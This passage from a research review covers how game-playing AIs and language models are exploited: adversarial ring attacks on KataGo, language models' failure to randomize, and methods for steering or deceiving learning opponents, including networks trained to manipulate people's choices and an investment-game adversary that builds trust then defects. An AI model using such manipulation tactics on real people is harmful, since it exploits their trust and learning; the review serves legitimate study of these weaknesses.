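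The defences did help, because attackers needed more training, and extra search often reduced their success. The newly trained attacker in the table had nearly stopped improving when it reached 4 percent at 4,096 visits. But in the nine-round experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to stop them, which limited how many variants the defender could practise against. Tseng and colleagues suggest faster ways of generating attacks, training methods such as PSRO or DeepNash's that might discover the ring unaided, and programs that keep updating while under attack.

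The vision transformer also failed, so the older type of network cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play itself, since an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits it. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but this result gives little reason to expect that change alone to remove the weakness.

In July 2026, the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat the Go program KataGo two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). Shin started with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 17 points, and in the second game he played to protect that lead (羊城晚报, 2026, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！*). KataGo had 20 seconds a move.

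In August, the former world number one Ke Jie said in a livestream that people could now beat the best Go programs by deliberately playing chaotic, apparently foolish moves. According to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), he claimed that this worked even when the program received a nine-stone handicap. His claim is anecdotal, but Tseng and colleagues also found that a human expert could carry out ring attacks against the defended programs.

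## Language models: choosing at random and reading an opponent

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and draws each token at random from probabilities that the network computes. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Most language models are highly predictable when they have to pick one of two moves, as in matching pennies, even though they produce text by random draws.

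Playing such games well takes up to three abilities: working out the right probabilities, making choices that follow them, and predicting the opponent. Models can have one of these without the others. In tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, could not follow a stated probability of 45 percent, but it exploited rock-paper-scissors bots better than people did.

### Choosing the mix

Foster tested six models on the unequal version of matching pennies, in which k multiplies one of Row's prizes. In equilibrium at k = 8, Row plays Top 50 percent of the time and Column plays Left 12.5 percent of the time. Foster ran Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning locally, while Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash ran on their developers' servers.

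Each prompt described a single decision against "another participant", listed every payoff and labeled the actions with neutral letters. It didn't mention equilibrium or tell the models to randomize. Foster used 12 versions of each prompt, with different letters and listing orders, and started a new conversation for every decision.

After reasoning, all six models chose Top in 95 to 99.7 percent of replies at k = 8, similar to the 96 percent of Goeree and Holt's students who chose it when the prize was large. The models' play as Column varied more. Gemma and Haiku chose Left 15 and 17 percent of the time, not far above the equilibrium share. Luna chose it 23 percent of the time, and Qwen and Gemini almost never did. Nemotron chose Left 47 percent of the time because, as Column, it picked whichever action the prompt listed first in 95.5 percent of its replies.

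When k was 2, the models chose Top about half the time because they nearly always picked the first-listed action, and Foster had listed each action first in half the prompts. As Row, Gemma chose the first-listed action in all 1,440 of its replies, and Haiku, Luna and Gemini each did so in 348 to 355 of 360. The models weren't mixing, since an opponent who knew the listing order could have predicted nearly every choice.

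Foster also read a random sample of 68 replies from the games with larger prizes. In all 16 of Gemma's replies, all 12 of Qwen's and all 20 of Haiku's, the model worked out an equilibrium mix and then argued for a single action. Haiku's replies were all from the Column role, and it sometimes got the mix wrong. Some Column replies chose Right because it had the larger equilibrium probability, and others chose Left because the two players together would earn more. In one reply, Gemma noted that it would be flipping a coin in equilibrium, then wrote "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top.

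This is defensible in a single round against a stranger who can't predict the choice, since both actions earn the same against an opponent playing the equilibrium strategy. It lowers the model's payoff once opponents learn what the model usually does with such a prompt. If Gemini played both roles at k = 8 with the frequencies Foster measured, Row would earn about 1.01 times the base prize per round, compared with 1.875 times in equilibrium.

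### Carrying out the mix

Foster's second task had no opponent and no prizes. The prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, from 1 to 99 percent, and otherwise to choose the other letter. When the probabilities were unequal, Haiku, Gemini, Gemma and Qwen chose the more likely letter every time they reasoned before answering. Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies and Nemotron in 46 of 3,840. A player following the instructions would have chosen it about 17 percent of the time.

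Reasoning before answering increased the average gap between Qwen's choice frequencies and the stated probabilities from 9 percentage points to 18. A model that answers immediately can randomize when its answer token is sampled, but once a model has reasoned its way to one letter, that letter is almost certain to be the next token.

In *Failure to Mix*, Yang and Zhang (2025) asked eight models to answer "1" with probability p and "0" otherwise, and showed that a model can switch sharply from one answer to the other as p changes. When p was 45 percent, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "1" in only 2 of 100 separate replies. When asked to choose between two words with even odds, it preferred some words to others, such as "sun" to "moon". But when the prompt asked for "sun" 49 percent of the time, the model never chose "sun".

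Raising a model's temperature makes its token draws more random. Setting it to the maximum had almost no effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers. In Foster's game, higher temperatures made the immediate answers of the three locally run models more variable, but pushed them towards an even split regardless of the equilibrium mix.

Models come closer to the target frequencies when they can see their earlier choices, but the order of their choices then becomes predictable. When Yang and Zhang asked for two decisions in one reply, with "1" to appear 49 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always answered "0" first and "1" second. When models made ten decisions with a 15 percent probability of "1", most models usually produced exactly one "1". Independent draws would produce three or more in about 18 percent of such sets.

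Foster's models also alternated when they could see their earlier choices. At even odds, five of the six switched letters 80 to 99 percent of the time. In matching pennies, an opponent who always bet on a switch would gain 0.6 points a round against a model that switched 80 percent of the time, and 0.98 against one that switched 99 percent of the time.

Some models also kept to a quota for each letter in these ten-decision sequences. All 48 of Gemma's sequences at even odds contained exactly five of each letter, which a fair coin would produce in about a quarter of sequences. When the prompt asked for a letter a third of the time, Gemma chose it exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences, compared with about 12 expected from independent draws. A quota makes the last choices predictable even without alternation, because an opponent who has counted the first nine can work out the tenth.

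### What a randomizer repairs

Foster then gave the models a randomizer, a tool that returned a new random number between 0 and 1. To choose a letter with probability 0.25, a model could request a number and choose that letter if the number was below 0.25. When the probabilities were stated, all six models used the tool in at least 99 percent of decisions. Their average error fell from 15–19 percentage points to 1–3, about what perfect randomization would produce in samples of this size.

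The game was harder because the models had to decide for themselves whether to use the tool and which probabilities to apply. The table gives the opponent's gain as a percentage of its equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all payoff settings.

| Model | Row used the tool, k = 8 | Row chose Top, k = 8: without tool | With tool | Opponent's gain: without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
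| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 95% | 55% | 26% | −2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 98% | 58% | 24% | 4% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 55% | 99% | 74% | 22% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 99% | 78% | 16% | 7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 100% | 99% | 24% | 11% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 97% | 53% | 56% | 14% |

Foster estimated the gains by splitting the replies to each prompt in half, finding the opponent's best fixed choice against one half, and calculating what that choice would earn against the other. With the tool available, an opponent could still gain about 4 to 14 percent against Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron. The gains against Haiku and Luna were not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the samples were small, and the data are also consistent with a gain of up to about 9 percent against Luna.

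Gemma and Nemotron remained exploitable for different reasons. Gemma used the tool in 98 percent of decisions when k was 2 but in only 7 percent when the prize was larger. Nemotron nearly always used the tool and followed stated probabilities accurately, but it was mostly carrying out the wrong mix. As Column at k = 8, it chose Left 31 percent of the time instead of 12.5 percent.

Gemma's results also show why pooled frequencies can mislead. With the tool, its average distance from the equilibrium frequencies rose slightly, yet the opponent's gain fell by more than half. Most of that improvement probably came from the k = 2 games, where Gemma chose at random instead of consistently preferring the first-listed action. The pooled share was about 50 percent both with and without the tool.

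Foster's game lasted one round, so these results describe how often a model makes each choice in response to a given prompt. They don't show what patterns the same models would produce over many rounds, or whether an opponent that adapts during play could find them.

### Playing many rounds

Vidler and Walsh (2025), in *Playing games with Large language models*, had GPT-4o-mini play rock-paper-scissors against itself. In single games, it chose rock 77 percent of the time, averaged over seven prompts. Adding the word "randomly" to one prompt raised the share of rock from 75 to 90 percent. In 100-round matches where each player saw the full history, the model chose rock 40 percent of the time, paper 43 percent and scissors 17 percent, on average.

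Longer play did not bring the model closer to equilibrium. Vidler and Walsh tried three prompts in matches of 1,000 rounds. With one prompt that spelled out the points, the players chose rock 87 percent of the time and tied 80 percent of rounds. The share of rock rose from 77 percent in the first 100 rounds to 89 percent in the rest. An opponent who always played paper would have gained about 0.86 points a round over the match.

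The players' shared preference for rock is enough to produce nearly all the ties. Two independent players who each choose rock 87 percent of the time, paper 12 percent and scissors 1 percent would tie in about 77 percent of rounds. Vidler and Walsh suggest that the players were settling for ties to avoid losses, but the preference for rock is a simpler explanation for most of the result.

In matching pennies, language models commonly fail by alternating between the two sides. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026), in *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, had four older models play 50-round matches with the equilibrium stated in the prompt. When they answered without reasoning, the three larger models, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen2.5-72B, chose each side about half the time, but did so by alternating. When they reasoned step by step, their frequencies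 moved further from one half.

If both players alternate between their two moves, the matcher wins every round when they are in step and the mismatcher wins every round when they are out of step. The loser could avoid this by repeating a single move, but Lekeas and Stamatopoulos found matches in which one player won every round even though both played each move at exactly the equilibrium frequency. In these matches, the models were set to always choose the most likely token. With ordinary random sampling, pairs of different large models also played at close to equilibrium frequencies, but one player finished as many as 64 points ahead after 50 rounds.

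### Why models fail to mix

Yang and Zhang suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning on problems that have one correct answer. Suppose one of two possible answers has a 60 percent chance of being correct. A model that always gives that answer is right 60 percent of the time, while a model that gives it 60 percent of the time and the other answer 40 percent of the time is right only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). Training on such problems therefore favours always choosing the most likely answer.

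This explanation fits the sharp threshold at 50 percent and Foster's finding that reasoning makes choices more deterministic. But it remains untested, because neither study compared the same model before and after this kind of training.

Labels and listing order also affect choices. Guo, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Randomness*, had 20 models each play 100 separate games of rock-paper-scissors. All 20 correctly stated that the equilibrium is to choose each move a third of the time, but none did so. GPT-4-turbo came closest, and Qwen-2.5-Max made the same choice every time.

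Most of the models preferred rock. Guo and colleagues checked whether this was because "rock" is the most common of the three words in the text that models learn from, but "paper" was more common in every large text collection they examined. When they replaced the moves with meaningless ten-letter strings, the choices were still uneven. In tests of four models with such labels, o1 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to choose the first option in the list, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 tended to choose the middle one.

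With the ordinary labels, GPT-4.5 tended to choose the move that beats the first one listed, so it mostly chose paper when the prompt listed rock first and rock when it listed scissors first. Guo and colleagues read its replies as suggesting that it treated the first-listed move as the opponent's likely choice.

Guo and colleagues also tried two methods that other researchers had developed to reduce order effects in multiple-choice tests. Neither brought the choices closer to an even split.

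Listing order seems to matter most when nothing else favours an action. In Foster's game, most reasoning models followed the order closely at k = 2, but at k = 8 the large prize outweighed it when they played Row. In Yang and Zhang's task, a one-point difference in the stated probabilities overrode a preference for a word or position. An opponent who knows the prompt can therefore exploit listing order mainly in symmetric games such as ordinary rock-paper-scissors.

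Lekeas and Stamatopoulos looked inside the networks for a mechanism, but their findings concern a different game, the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. A player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both are better off if both cooperate than if both defect. The equilibrium is for both to defect, which requires no randomness. When the models answered without reasoning, the three larger ones cooperated in every round, while the small Llama-3-8B almost always defected.

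The researchers used a logit lens, which converts the network's state after each layer into probabilities for the possible answers. In Llama-3-8B, defecting was more likely through the first three-quarters of the layers. The probability of cooperating then rose to 95 percent near the end, before the last layer cut it to 39 percent. Llama-3-70B showed the same late rise, but the final drop was smaller, leaving the probability at 82 percent.

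A causal test used a direction identified in Llama-3-8B's internal activity, meaning a weighted combination of the numbers that pass through the network. The test fixed the activity along that direction at 20 different values, in one layer and at the last position before the answer. The probability of cooperating rose with each increase in the value, from 0 to 92.5 percent. This is good evidence that the direction affects the choice in that model.

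The effect depended on wording. When Lekeas and Stamatopoulos replaced "Cooperate" and "Defect" with "Circle" and "Square", the late rise disappeared and the larger models stopped cooperating in every round. Changing activity along the same direction did not control choices in matching pennies, so the mechanism does not explain why models alternate or cannot follow stated probabilities.

### Finding an opponent's pattern

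A player who randomizes badly can still predict an opponent well. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared four language models with 411 people whose games Brockbank and Vul had recorded. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT 5.1 and GPT OSS 120B. Each model played 20 games of 300 rounds against each of 15 rock-paper-scissors bots.

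Seven of the bots followed a fixed rule, such as playing the move that beats the player's last move, in 90 percent of rounds. The other eight were adaptive bots that countered the player's most likely next move, like those in Brockbank and Vul's earlier experiment. A win earned 3 points, a tie 0 and a loss −1, which doesn't change the equilibrium.

Against the fixed bots, the two Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won more often than people, mainly because they found the patterns sooner. By the end of the games, people won about as often as these three models. People and GPT OSS did little better than chance against the three most complex fixed bots. The three stronger models did better against two of those bots, but no player could exploit the most complex one.

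GPT OSS won less often as games went on, even though it had more evidence about its opponent. Wang and colleagues suggest that it had trouble using a long history. The stronger models' results differ greatly from earlier ones. In 10-round games reported in 2024, GPT-3.5 did no better than random play, and GPT-4 showed basic opponent modelling but did worse than people.

All players won less often against the adaptive bots. Against the two hardest, people and GPT OSS won less than a third of rounds, so they would have done better playing at random. The Gemini models and GPT 5.1 won slightly more than a third. They avoided being exploited but gained very little, even though a player could have beaten these bots consistently by tracking what they were counting.

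One difficulty in exploiting an adaptive bot is noticing when to switch options, because a successful reply becomes less effective with use, as it did against the simplest of Brockbank and Vul's bots. *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent* (2026), which analyses one such bot, notes that each time a player uses an option, its chance of winning next time either stays the same or falls.

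### What the models seem to track

To find out why some players did better, Wang and colleagues looked for short programs that could predict each player's choices. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve their scores. They scored each program on its predictive accuracy and simplicity. For each player, they then selected the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one.

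All the selected programs combined two kinds of learning. One part learned the value of each move from past rewards, as in the models of the mice's choices. Another was an opponent model, which counted the opponent's past moves to forecast the next one. The opponent models differed in size:

- The programs for people and GPT OSS kept three numbers, recording how often the opponent had played each move.
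- The programs for both Gemini models kept nine, recording how often each move had followed each previous move.
- The program for GPT 5.1 kept 27, so it could take still more of the recent history into account.

Suppose a bot cycles through rock, paper and scissors. The three-number model counts each move equally often, so it can't predict the next one. The nine-number model soon learns that paper follows rock. The program for people could eventually beat this bot too, because it learned separate values for moves depending on what both players had just done, but it would have to learn by trial and error which move wins in each situation. This may be why people caught up with the models later in the games.

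Wang and colleagues describe the programs as hypotheses that fit the data. A program can predict a player's choices without working the way the player does, and the preference for simple programs also affects the result. The program for people describes an average person, so it may miss what skilled players do. The researchers suggest looking inside the language models for matching computations but have not yet done so.

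None of the selected programs accounted for an opponent that models the player in return, which would explain the weak results against adaptive bots. But Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about a related model in *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*. They had GPT-5, a DeepSeek model and 184 people play rock-paper-scissors against programs with three levels of reasoning, for 40 rounds each. The most sophisticated program accounted for the player's predictions of its own behaviour.

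GPT-5 adjusted its depth of reasoning to the opponent and did better than people. The two studies are hard to compare directly because they used different opponents and different methods of analysis. Sohail and colleagues fitted models designed in advance to represent different depths of reasoning, while AlphaEvolve searched for any short program that predicted well. Whether a language model appears to reason about what its opponent expects may therefore depend partly on how researchers analyse its choices.

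Sohail and colleagues also tested models as the worker in the inspection game, against an employer program that adapted to the worker over 150 rounds. GPT-5 earned an average of 26.6 points a round, not significantly different from what people earned. Three older models earned much less with an ordinary prompt, but improved when prompted to predict the employer's choice before making their own.

| Model | Ordinary prompt, points per round | Prediction first | Accuracy of predictions |
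|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |

Better forecasts can't fully explain the improvement, because Gemini's earnings rose even though its predictions were worse than chance. Across the eight groups of players, including people, those that switched choices more often tended to earn more. The prompt may have helped partly by making the models less repetitive.

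### Reading a record and writing a program

Language models can also misread a pattern even when the evidence is clear. In *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models records of 100 to 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors and asked them to identify the two players' strategies from a list. Some players chose moves with fixed probabilities, and others reacted to earlier moves by a fixed rule. A simple statistical program, which picked the strategies most likely to have produced the record, was right every time.

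All seven model configurations did worse, on average, at identifying players who reacted to earlier moves, though the difference was not statistically significant for GPT-5. Longer records did not help and often reduced accuracy, even though they fitted within the models' context windows. GPT OSS's declining win rate may be another example of this problem.

The researchers then asked four models to predict the next move of players who reacted to the opponent's last move by a fixed rule, so anyone who knew the rule could predict every move. DeepSeek Reasoner was right 93 percent of the time and GPT-5 83 percent, but GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek Chat were right only a little over half the time.

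A model could match an opponent's move frequencies without identifying its strategy. In 42 percent of the 282 cases where models identified the wrong strategy, the overall move frequencies were within about two percentage points of the correct ones. These wrong answers would look nearly perfect if only the frequencies were checked, but a player relying on them could still lose to an opponent whose next move depends on the last one.

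Researchers can also study how a language model represents its opponent by following its written reasoning. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) measures, after each sentence, how strongly a model favours each description of its opponent and each possible choice. In one example from a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the model became confident that its opponent always cooperates, then moved sharply towards defecting. Measuring both separates recognizing the opponent from choosing a reply, although a fixed reply is enough in that game.

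A language model can avoid some of these difficulties by writing a program to play for it. Yang and Zhang report that GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the right probabilities when explicitly asked for code. The best single program in Hennes and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiments searched for patterns up to eight moves long. It also predicted what the opponent would expect from it, as Iocaine Powder did, and chose at random when its predictions tied.

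## Steering an opponent that is still learning

A frozen policy stays the same however often it loses, so an opponent only has to find its pattern and exploit it. A learner changes its policy in response to what it sees, so an opponent's moves can both win points now and push the learner towards habits the opponent can exploit later. The "bait and switch" programs in the rock-paper-scissors contests were hand-written attempts at this. Researchers have since worked out how much an opponent can gain from such steering, and have trained networks to do it.

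### Beating a learner that counts

Suppose a matcher always plays the opponent's most frequent past move, and plays heads when the opponent has played heads and tails equally often. This is fictitious play, also known as follow-the-leader. A mismatcher who knows the rule can start with tails and then alternate.

| Round | Mismatcher's record so far | Matcher plays | Mismatcher plays | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
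| 1 | None | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher |
| 2 | 1 tails | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher |
| 3 | 1 heads, 1 tails | Heads | Tails | Mismatcher |
| 4 | 1 heads, 2 tails | Tails | Heads | Mismatcher |

The record is tied again after every second round, so the matcher loses every round. If the mismatcher started with heads instead, it would win only every second round. If the matcher broke ties at random, the odd rounds would be fair, but it would still lose every even round, for an average loss of half a point a round.

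The mismatcher's sequence is completely predictable, but the matcher misses the pattern because it counts moves and ignores their order. The matcher loses a point every round when either fixed action would have broken even, so its regret grows by the same amount.

Multiplicative weights limits the learner's losses by changing probabilities gradually. With a step size of 0.5, if the mismatcher plays tails once, the matcher's probability of tails rises from 50 to 73 percent. The mismatcher then plays heads, which gains 0.46 points on average and returns the matcher to an even split. Alternating between tails and heads therefore earns the mismatcher an average of 0.23 points a round. With a step size of 0.012, which is about the best choice for a game of 10,000 rounds, alternating earns only 0.006 points a round, or 60 points in total.

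### Which no-regret learners are protected

In a zero-sum game, a no-regret learner's average loss beyond the value of the game shrinks towards zero, so no opponent can average much more than that value over a long run of play. In other games, the opponent's gain need not be the learner's loss, so a limit on the learner's losses doesn't directly limit what the opponent can earn.

The usual benchmark in those games is the Stackelberg value, the most a player could earn by announcing a mixed strategy in advance to someone who then plays a best response. Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that a player can get arbitrarily close to this value against any no-regret learner, provided none of the learner's actions is redundant. The player uses the strategy it would have announced, adjusted slightly so that the desired reply is strictly the learner's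 best. Any other reply then adds to the learner's regret, so the learner can use other replies in only a small share of rounds.

An opponent can't earn more than the Stackelberg value in the long run if any of these conditions holds:

- The two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.
- The learner has only two actions.
- The learner has no swap regret, which is a stricter requirement than having no regret. For each action, it looks only at the rounds in which the learner used that action, and asks whether a different one would have earned more in those rounds.

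Without these protections, a learner can give away much more. The game below follows an example by Deng and colleagues. Row is the steering player, and each cell lists Row's points first.

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Middle | Learner: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Row: Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

Row can win points only by playing Bottom when the learner plays Right. If Row announced that it would play Bottom more than half the time, the learner would choose Middle and Row would lose 2 points a round. If Row announced Bottom half the time or less, it would average at most 0 against any reply, so the Stackelberg value is 0.

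Now suppose the learner always picks the action that would have earned the most so far. Over 1,000 rounds, Row plays Top 500 times and then Bottom 500 times:

1. In the first 500 rounds, the learner chooses Left. By the end of this phase Left's total is 50, Right's is 0 and Middle's is −500.
2. Row switches to Bottom, and Left loses its lead in 50 rounds.
3. Right now has the best total, because Middle needs the rest of the game to recover from −500. The learner chooses Right for about 450 rounds, and Row wins 2 points in each.

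Row earns about 900 points, compared with 0 from the best announced strategy. The learner finishes with about 0 points, and no single action would have earned more over the whole game, so it has no regret. But Middle would have earned it 450 points in the 450 rounds when it chose Right. A learner with no swap regret would have had to correct this. With only two actions, a learner with no regret also has no swap regret, so Row can't exploit it this way.

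Multiplicative weights and several other standard no-regret methods are vulnerable to this strategy. Deng and colleagues call them "mean-based" because they rarely choose an action whose total past payoff is clearly lower than another's. These totals are therefore almost enough to predict the learner's next move, and the opponent's moves control how the totals change.

A learner's opponent may first have to discover which strategy to announce. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) gives a family of games in which the number of rounds this takes grows exponentially with the number of actions against mean-based learners, but only polynomially against learners with no swap regret. A learner with no swap regret limits what its opponent can earn, but in these games it also lets the opponent reach that limit much sooner.

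### The deception bonus

In *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games*, Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2026) study opponents whose choices depend only on how often a player has used each action. They compare deception to a pool shark playing badly until someone bets money. They define honest play as announcing a fixed mixed strategy and keeping to it, so choosing at random isn't deceptive in itself. The deception bonus is how much more a player earns from the best sequence of moves than from the best announced strategy.

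In the matching pennies example above, the bonus is one point per round. By this definition, the people who beat fictitious play in David Messick's 1967 experiment also earned a deception bonus.

Steering earns no bonus in games where one of the learner's actions is best whatever the other player does, because no record of play can change the learner's reply. In other games the bonus has no upper limit. Ahmadi and colleagues add a third action to matching pennies and give the steering player a jackpot if both players choose it. The third action also earns the learner a tiny amount against heads or tails. After the steering player has played heads once and tails once, the learner's heads and tails each have a total payoff of zero, so it picks the third action and the steering player takes the jackpot. If the steering player instead announced that it would play the third action with more than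 a tiny probability, the learner would avoid that action.

Steering can require sacrificing points in some rounds. In another of their games, a player who always gives the best reply to the learner's next move earns 1 point a round. With the game's large prize set at 10, a player who makes the worse move every other round averages 5 points a round. Announcing a half-and-half mix would earn about the same, so the gain here comes from planning ahead and not from deception.

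A profitable plan may also take a very long time to carry out. Ahmadi and colleagues construct a game in which the steering player wins a prize only when the learner plays one particular action. The learner plays it only after the totals for its other actions have cancelled out exactly. When the steering player has five actions and the payoffs are based on the primes 11, 13, 17 and 19, this first happens in round 12,901.

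When the steering player has few actions, a computer can find the best deception exactly. The learner ignores the order of the steering player's past moves, so the computer needs to store only the best total payoff for each combination of counts of how often that player has used each action. Over 1,000 rounds, two actions give about half a million combinations, but ten actions give roughly 3 × 10²³.

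Ahmadi and colleagues proved that, even in zero-sum games, it is NP-hard to find a sequence of actions guaranteed to earn any fixed fraction of the best possible payoff against follow-the-leader. Computer scientists generally believe that NP-hard problems have no fast general solution, so there is probably no fast way to find such a sequence in every game. In matching pennies, though, the best sequence is simply to alternate between heads and tails.

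Ahmadi and colleagues also measured the bonus against follow-the-leader in games with random payoffs, 500 for each setting. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where the players' payoffs were unrelated. It grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds in both types of game, and in zero-sum games it also grew with the number of actions. They suggest that when payoffs are unrelated, some outcomes suit both players, so honest play already does well.

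### Networks trained to steer people

People don't follow a known formula, so steering them requires a model of how they learn. For each of three tasks, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a recurrent neural network to predict people's choices. They then used reinforcement learning to train a second network, the adversary, to steer the first, because training the adversary directly on people would have taken far too long. Finally, they tested the adversary on new participants.

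In the first task, people repeatedly chose between a left and a right square, and some choices earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would earn a reward. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each side but aimed to make people choose one target side. The 157 participants chose that side 70 percent of the time.

In simulations, the adversary first rewarded the target side repeatedly, then less often once the player had formed a preference for it. It assigned the other side's rewards to rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that side, so the player missed most of them. If a simulated player tended to return to the target after one unrewarded choice of the other side, the adversary placed a reward on the other side just after the player had left it.

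These tactics depended on the kind of learner. An adversary trained against a Q-learning program got it to choose the target 73 percent of the time, but reached only 58 percent against the network that imitated people. The adversary trained for people reached only 55 percent against the Q-learner. An opponent with the wrong model of how someone learns may therefore gain little.

The second task asked people to press a key for a common symbol and not to press it for a rare one. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and never saw the responses. People made 11.7 errors on average over 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

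The third task was a ten-round investment game. In each round, the participant received 20 units and chose how much to send to the adversary. The experimenters tripled that amount, and the adversary decided how much to return. One adversary, trained to earn as much as possible, repaid generously early on, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a partner that repaid at random. A second adversary, trained to equalise earnings, left a smaller gap between the two players' earnings than the random partner did.

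The results show that people's learning can be steered, but they don't measure how much an opponent could win from them in matching pennies. In the task with the strongest effect, the adversary controlled the rewards directly. An opponent in matching pennies can influence a player's rewards only through its choice of move, which also affects its own score.

### Shaping another program's updates

Reinforcement-learning researchers call this kind of steering opponent shaping. The target is usually a naive learner, which adjusts its policy as if the other player's policy were fixed. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced LOLA, a method that takes the opponent's next update into account.

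Let x and y be the numbers that define the two players' policies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected payoffs. A naive learner changes x to raise V₁ while treating y as fixed. LOLA raises the payoff it expects after a naive opponent has taken its next learning step. That step depends on x, which adds a second term to the update:

change in x = δ × ∂V₁/∂x + δη × (∂V₁/∂y) × (∂²V₂/∂x∂y),

where δ and η are the two players' step sizes. The last factor measures how changing x would alter the opponent's next step, and the factor before it measures how much that step matters to player 1.

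In matching pennies, if p and q are the matcher's and mismatcher's probabilities of heads, the matcher's update becomes

change in p = δ × [2(2q − 1) − 8η(2p − 1)].

The first part moves the matcher towards the mismatcher's more likely choice, as naive learning does. The second pulls p back towards one half, because a matcher who favours heads will soon face an opponent who favours tails. This pull works like the regularization that stops other learning rules from cycling.

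Foerster and colleagues tested policies that could react to the last round. In matching pennies, pairs of LOLA agents ended up choosing heads and tails with close to equal probability in 98.8 percent of cases, while pairs of naive learners never did. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, naive learners mostly learned to defect. In 81 percent of cases, LOLA pairs learned tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

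LOLA accounts for only the opponent's next update and relies on an assumed rule for how the opponent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) introduced M-FOS, which has neither limit. M-FOS treats the opponent's whole learning run as one long game, in which each move is the choice of a policy for the next episode. After each episode, the opponent updates its policy and M-FOS chooses its own next policy based on both players' current ones, for 100 updates in total. Training repeats this process with many new opponents and adjusts M-FOS to earn more reward over a whole run, so it can accept early losses that lead to larger gains later.

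The table gives average points per round for the first and second player in each pairing. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player earns −1 when both cooperate and −2 when both defect.

| Pairing | Matching pennies | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA and naive learner | 0.02, −0.02 | −1.30, −1.52 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 0.20, −0.20 | −0.51, −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | 0.19, −0.19 | −0.73, −2.09 |
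| LOLA and LOLA | 0, 0 | −1.09, −1.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | 0, 0 | −1.01, −1.01 |

In matching pennies, LOLA moved towards equilibrium against the naive learner, so neither player gained much. M-FOS kept the naive learner moving in a cycle and stayed one step ahead of it. The zero-sum guarantee doesn't rule this out, because it applies to no-regret rules over long play, and these opponents made 100 updates with a fixed step size.

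In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the naive learner was cooperating, then alternated between mild exploitation and outright defection. The naive learner scored less than the −2 it could have secured by always defecting.

A learner that converges in self-play can still be exploited by other kinds of opponent, as the results for LOLA show. Two LOLA agents settle at equilibrium in matching pennies, yet M-FOS wins almost as much from LOLA as from a naive learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, Foerster and colleagues found no gain from anticipating LOLA's update, but they warned that a broader search might find a way to exploit it. Lu and colleagues found one with only one of their two training methods; with the other, M-FOS and LOLA cooperated.

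In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) adapted the approach to a small language model, Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. One copy updated its weights after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, saw running counts of past outcomes and updated only after its opponent had learned from five episodes. The shaper learned to steer its opponent into exploitable play in the prisoner's dilemma, matching pennies and Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. These opponents were training as they played, so the results don't necessarily apply to a language model with fixed weights that adapts only by reading its conversation history.

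### When both players try to shape

LOLA is designed on the assumption that its opponent is a naive learner, which is wrong when the opponent is another LOLA agent. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent tries to shape the other without accounting for the other's attempt to shape it. In Lu and colleagues' version of Chicken, a player who goes straight wins 1 point if the other swerves, but both lose 100 if they crash. Against a naive learner, LOLA goes straight until the opponent learns to swerve, and earns 0.94 points a round. Two LOLA agents both go straight and lose an average of 86 points a round.

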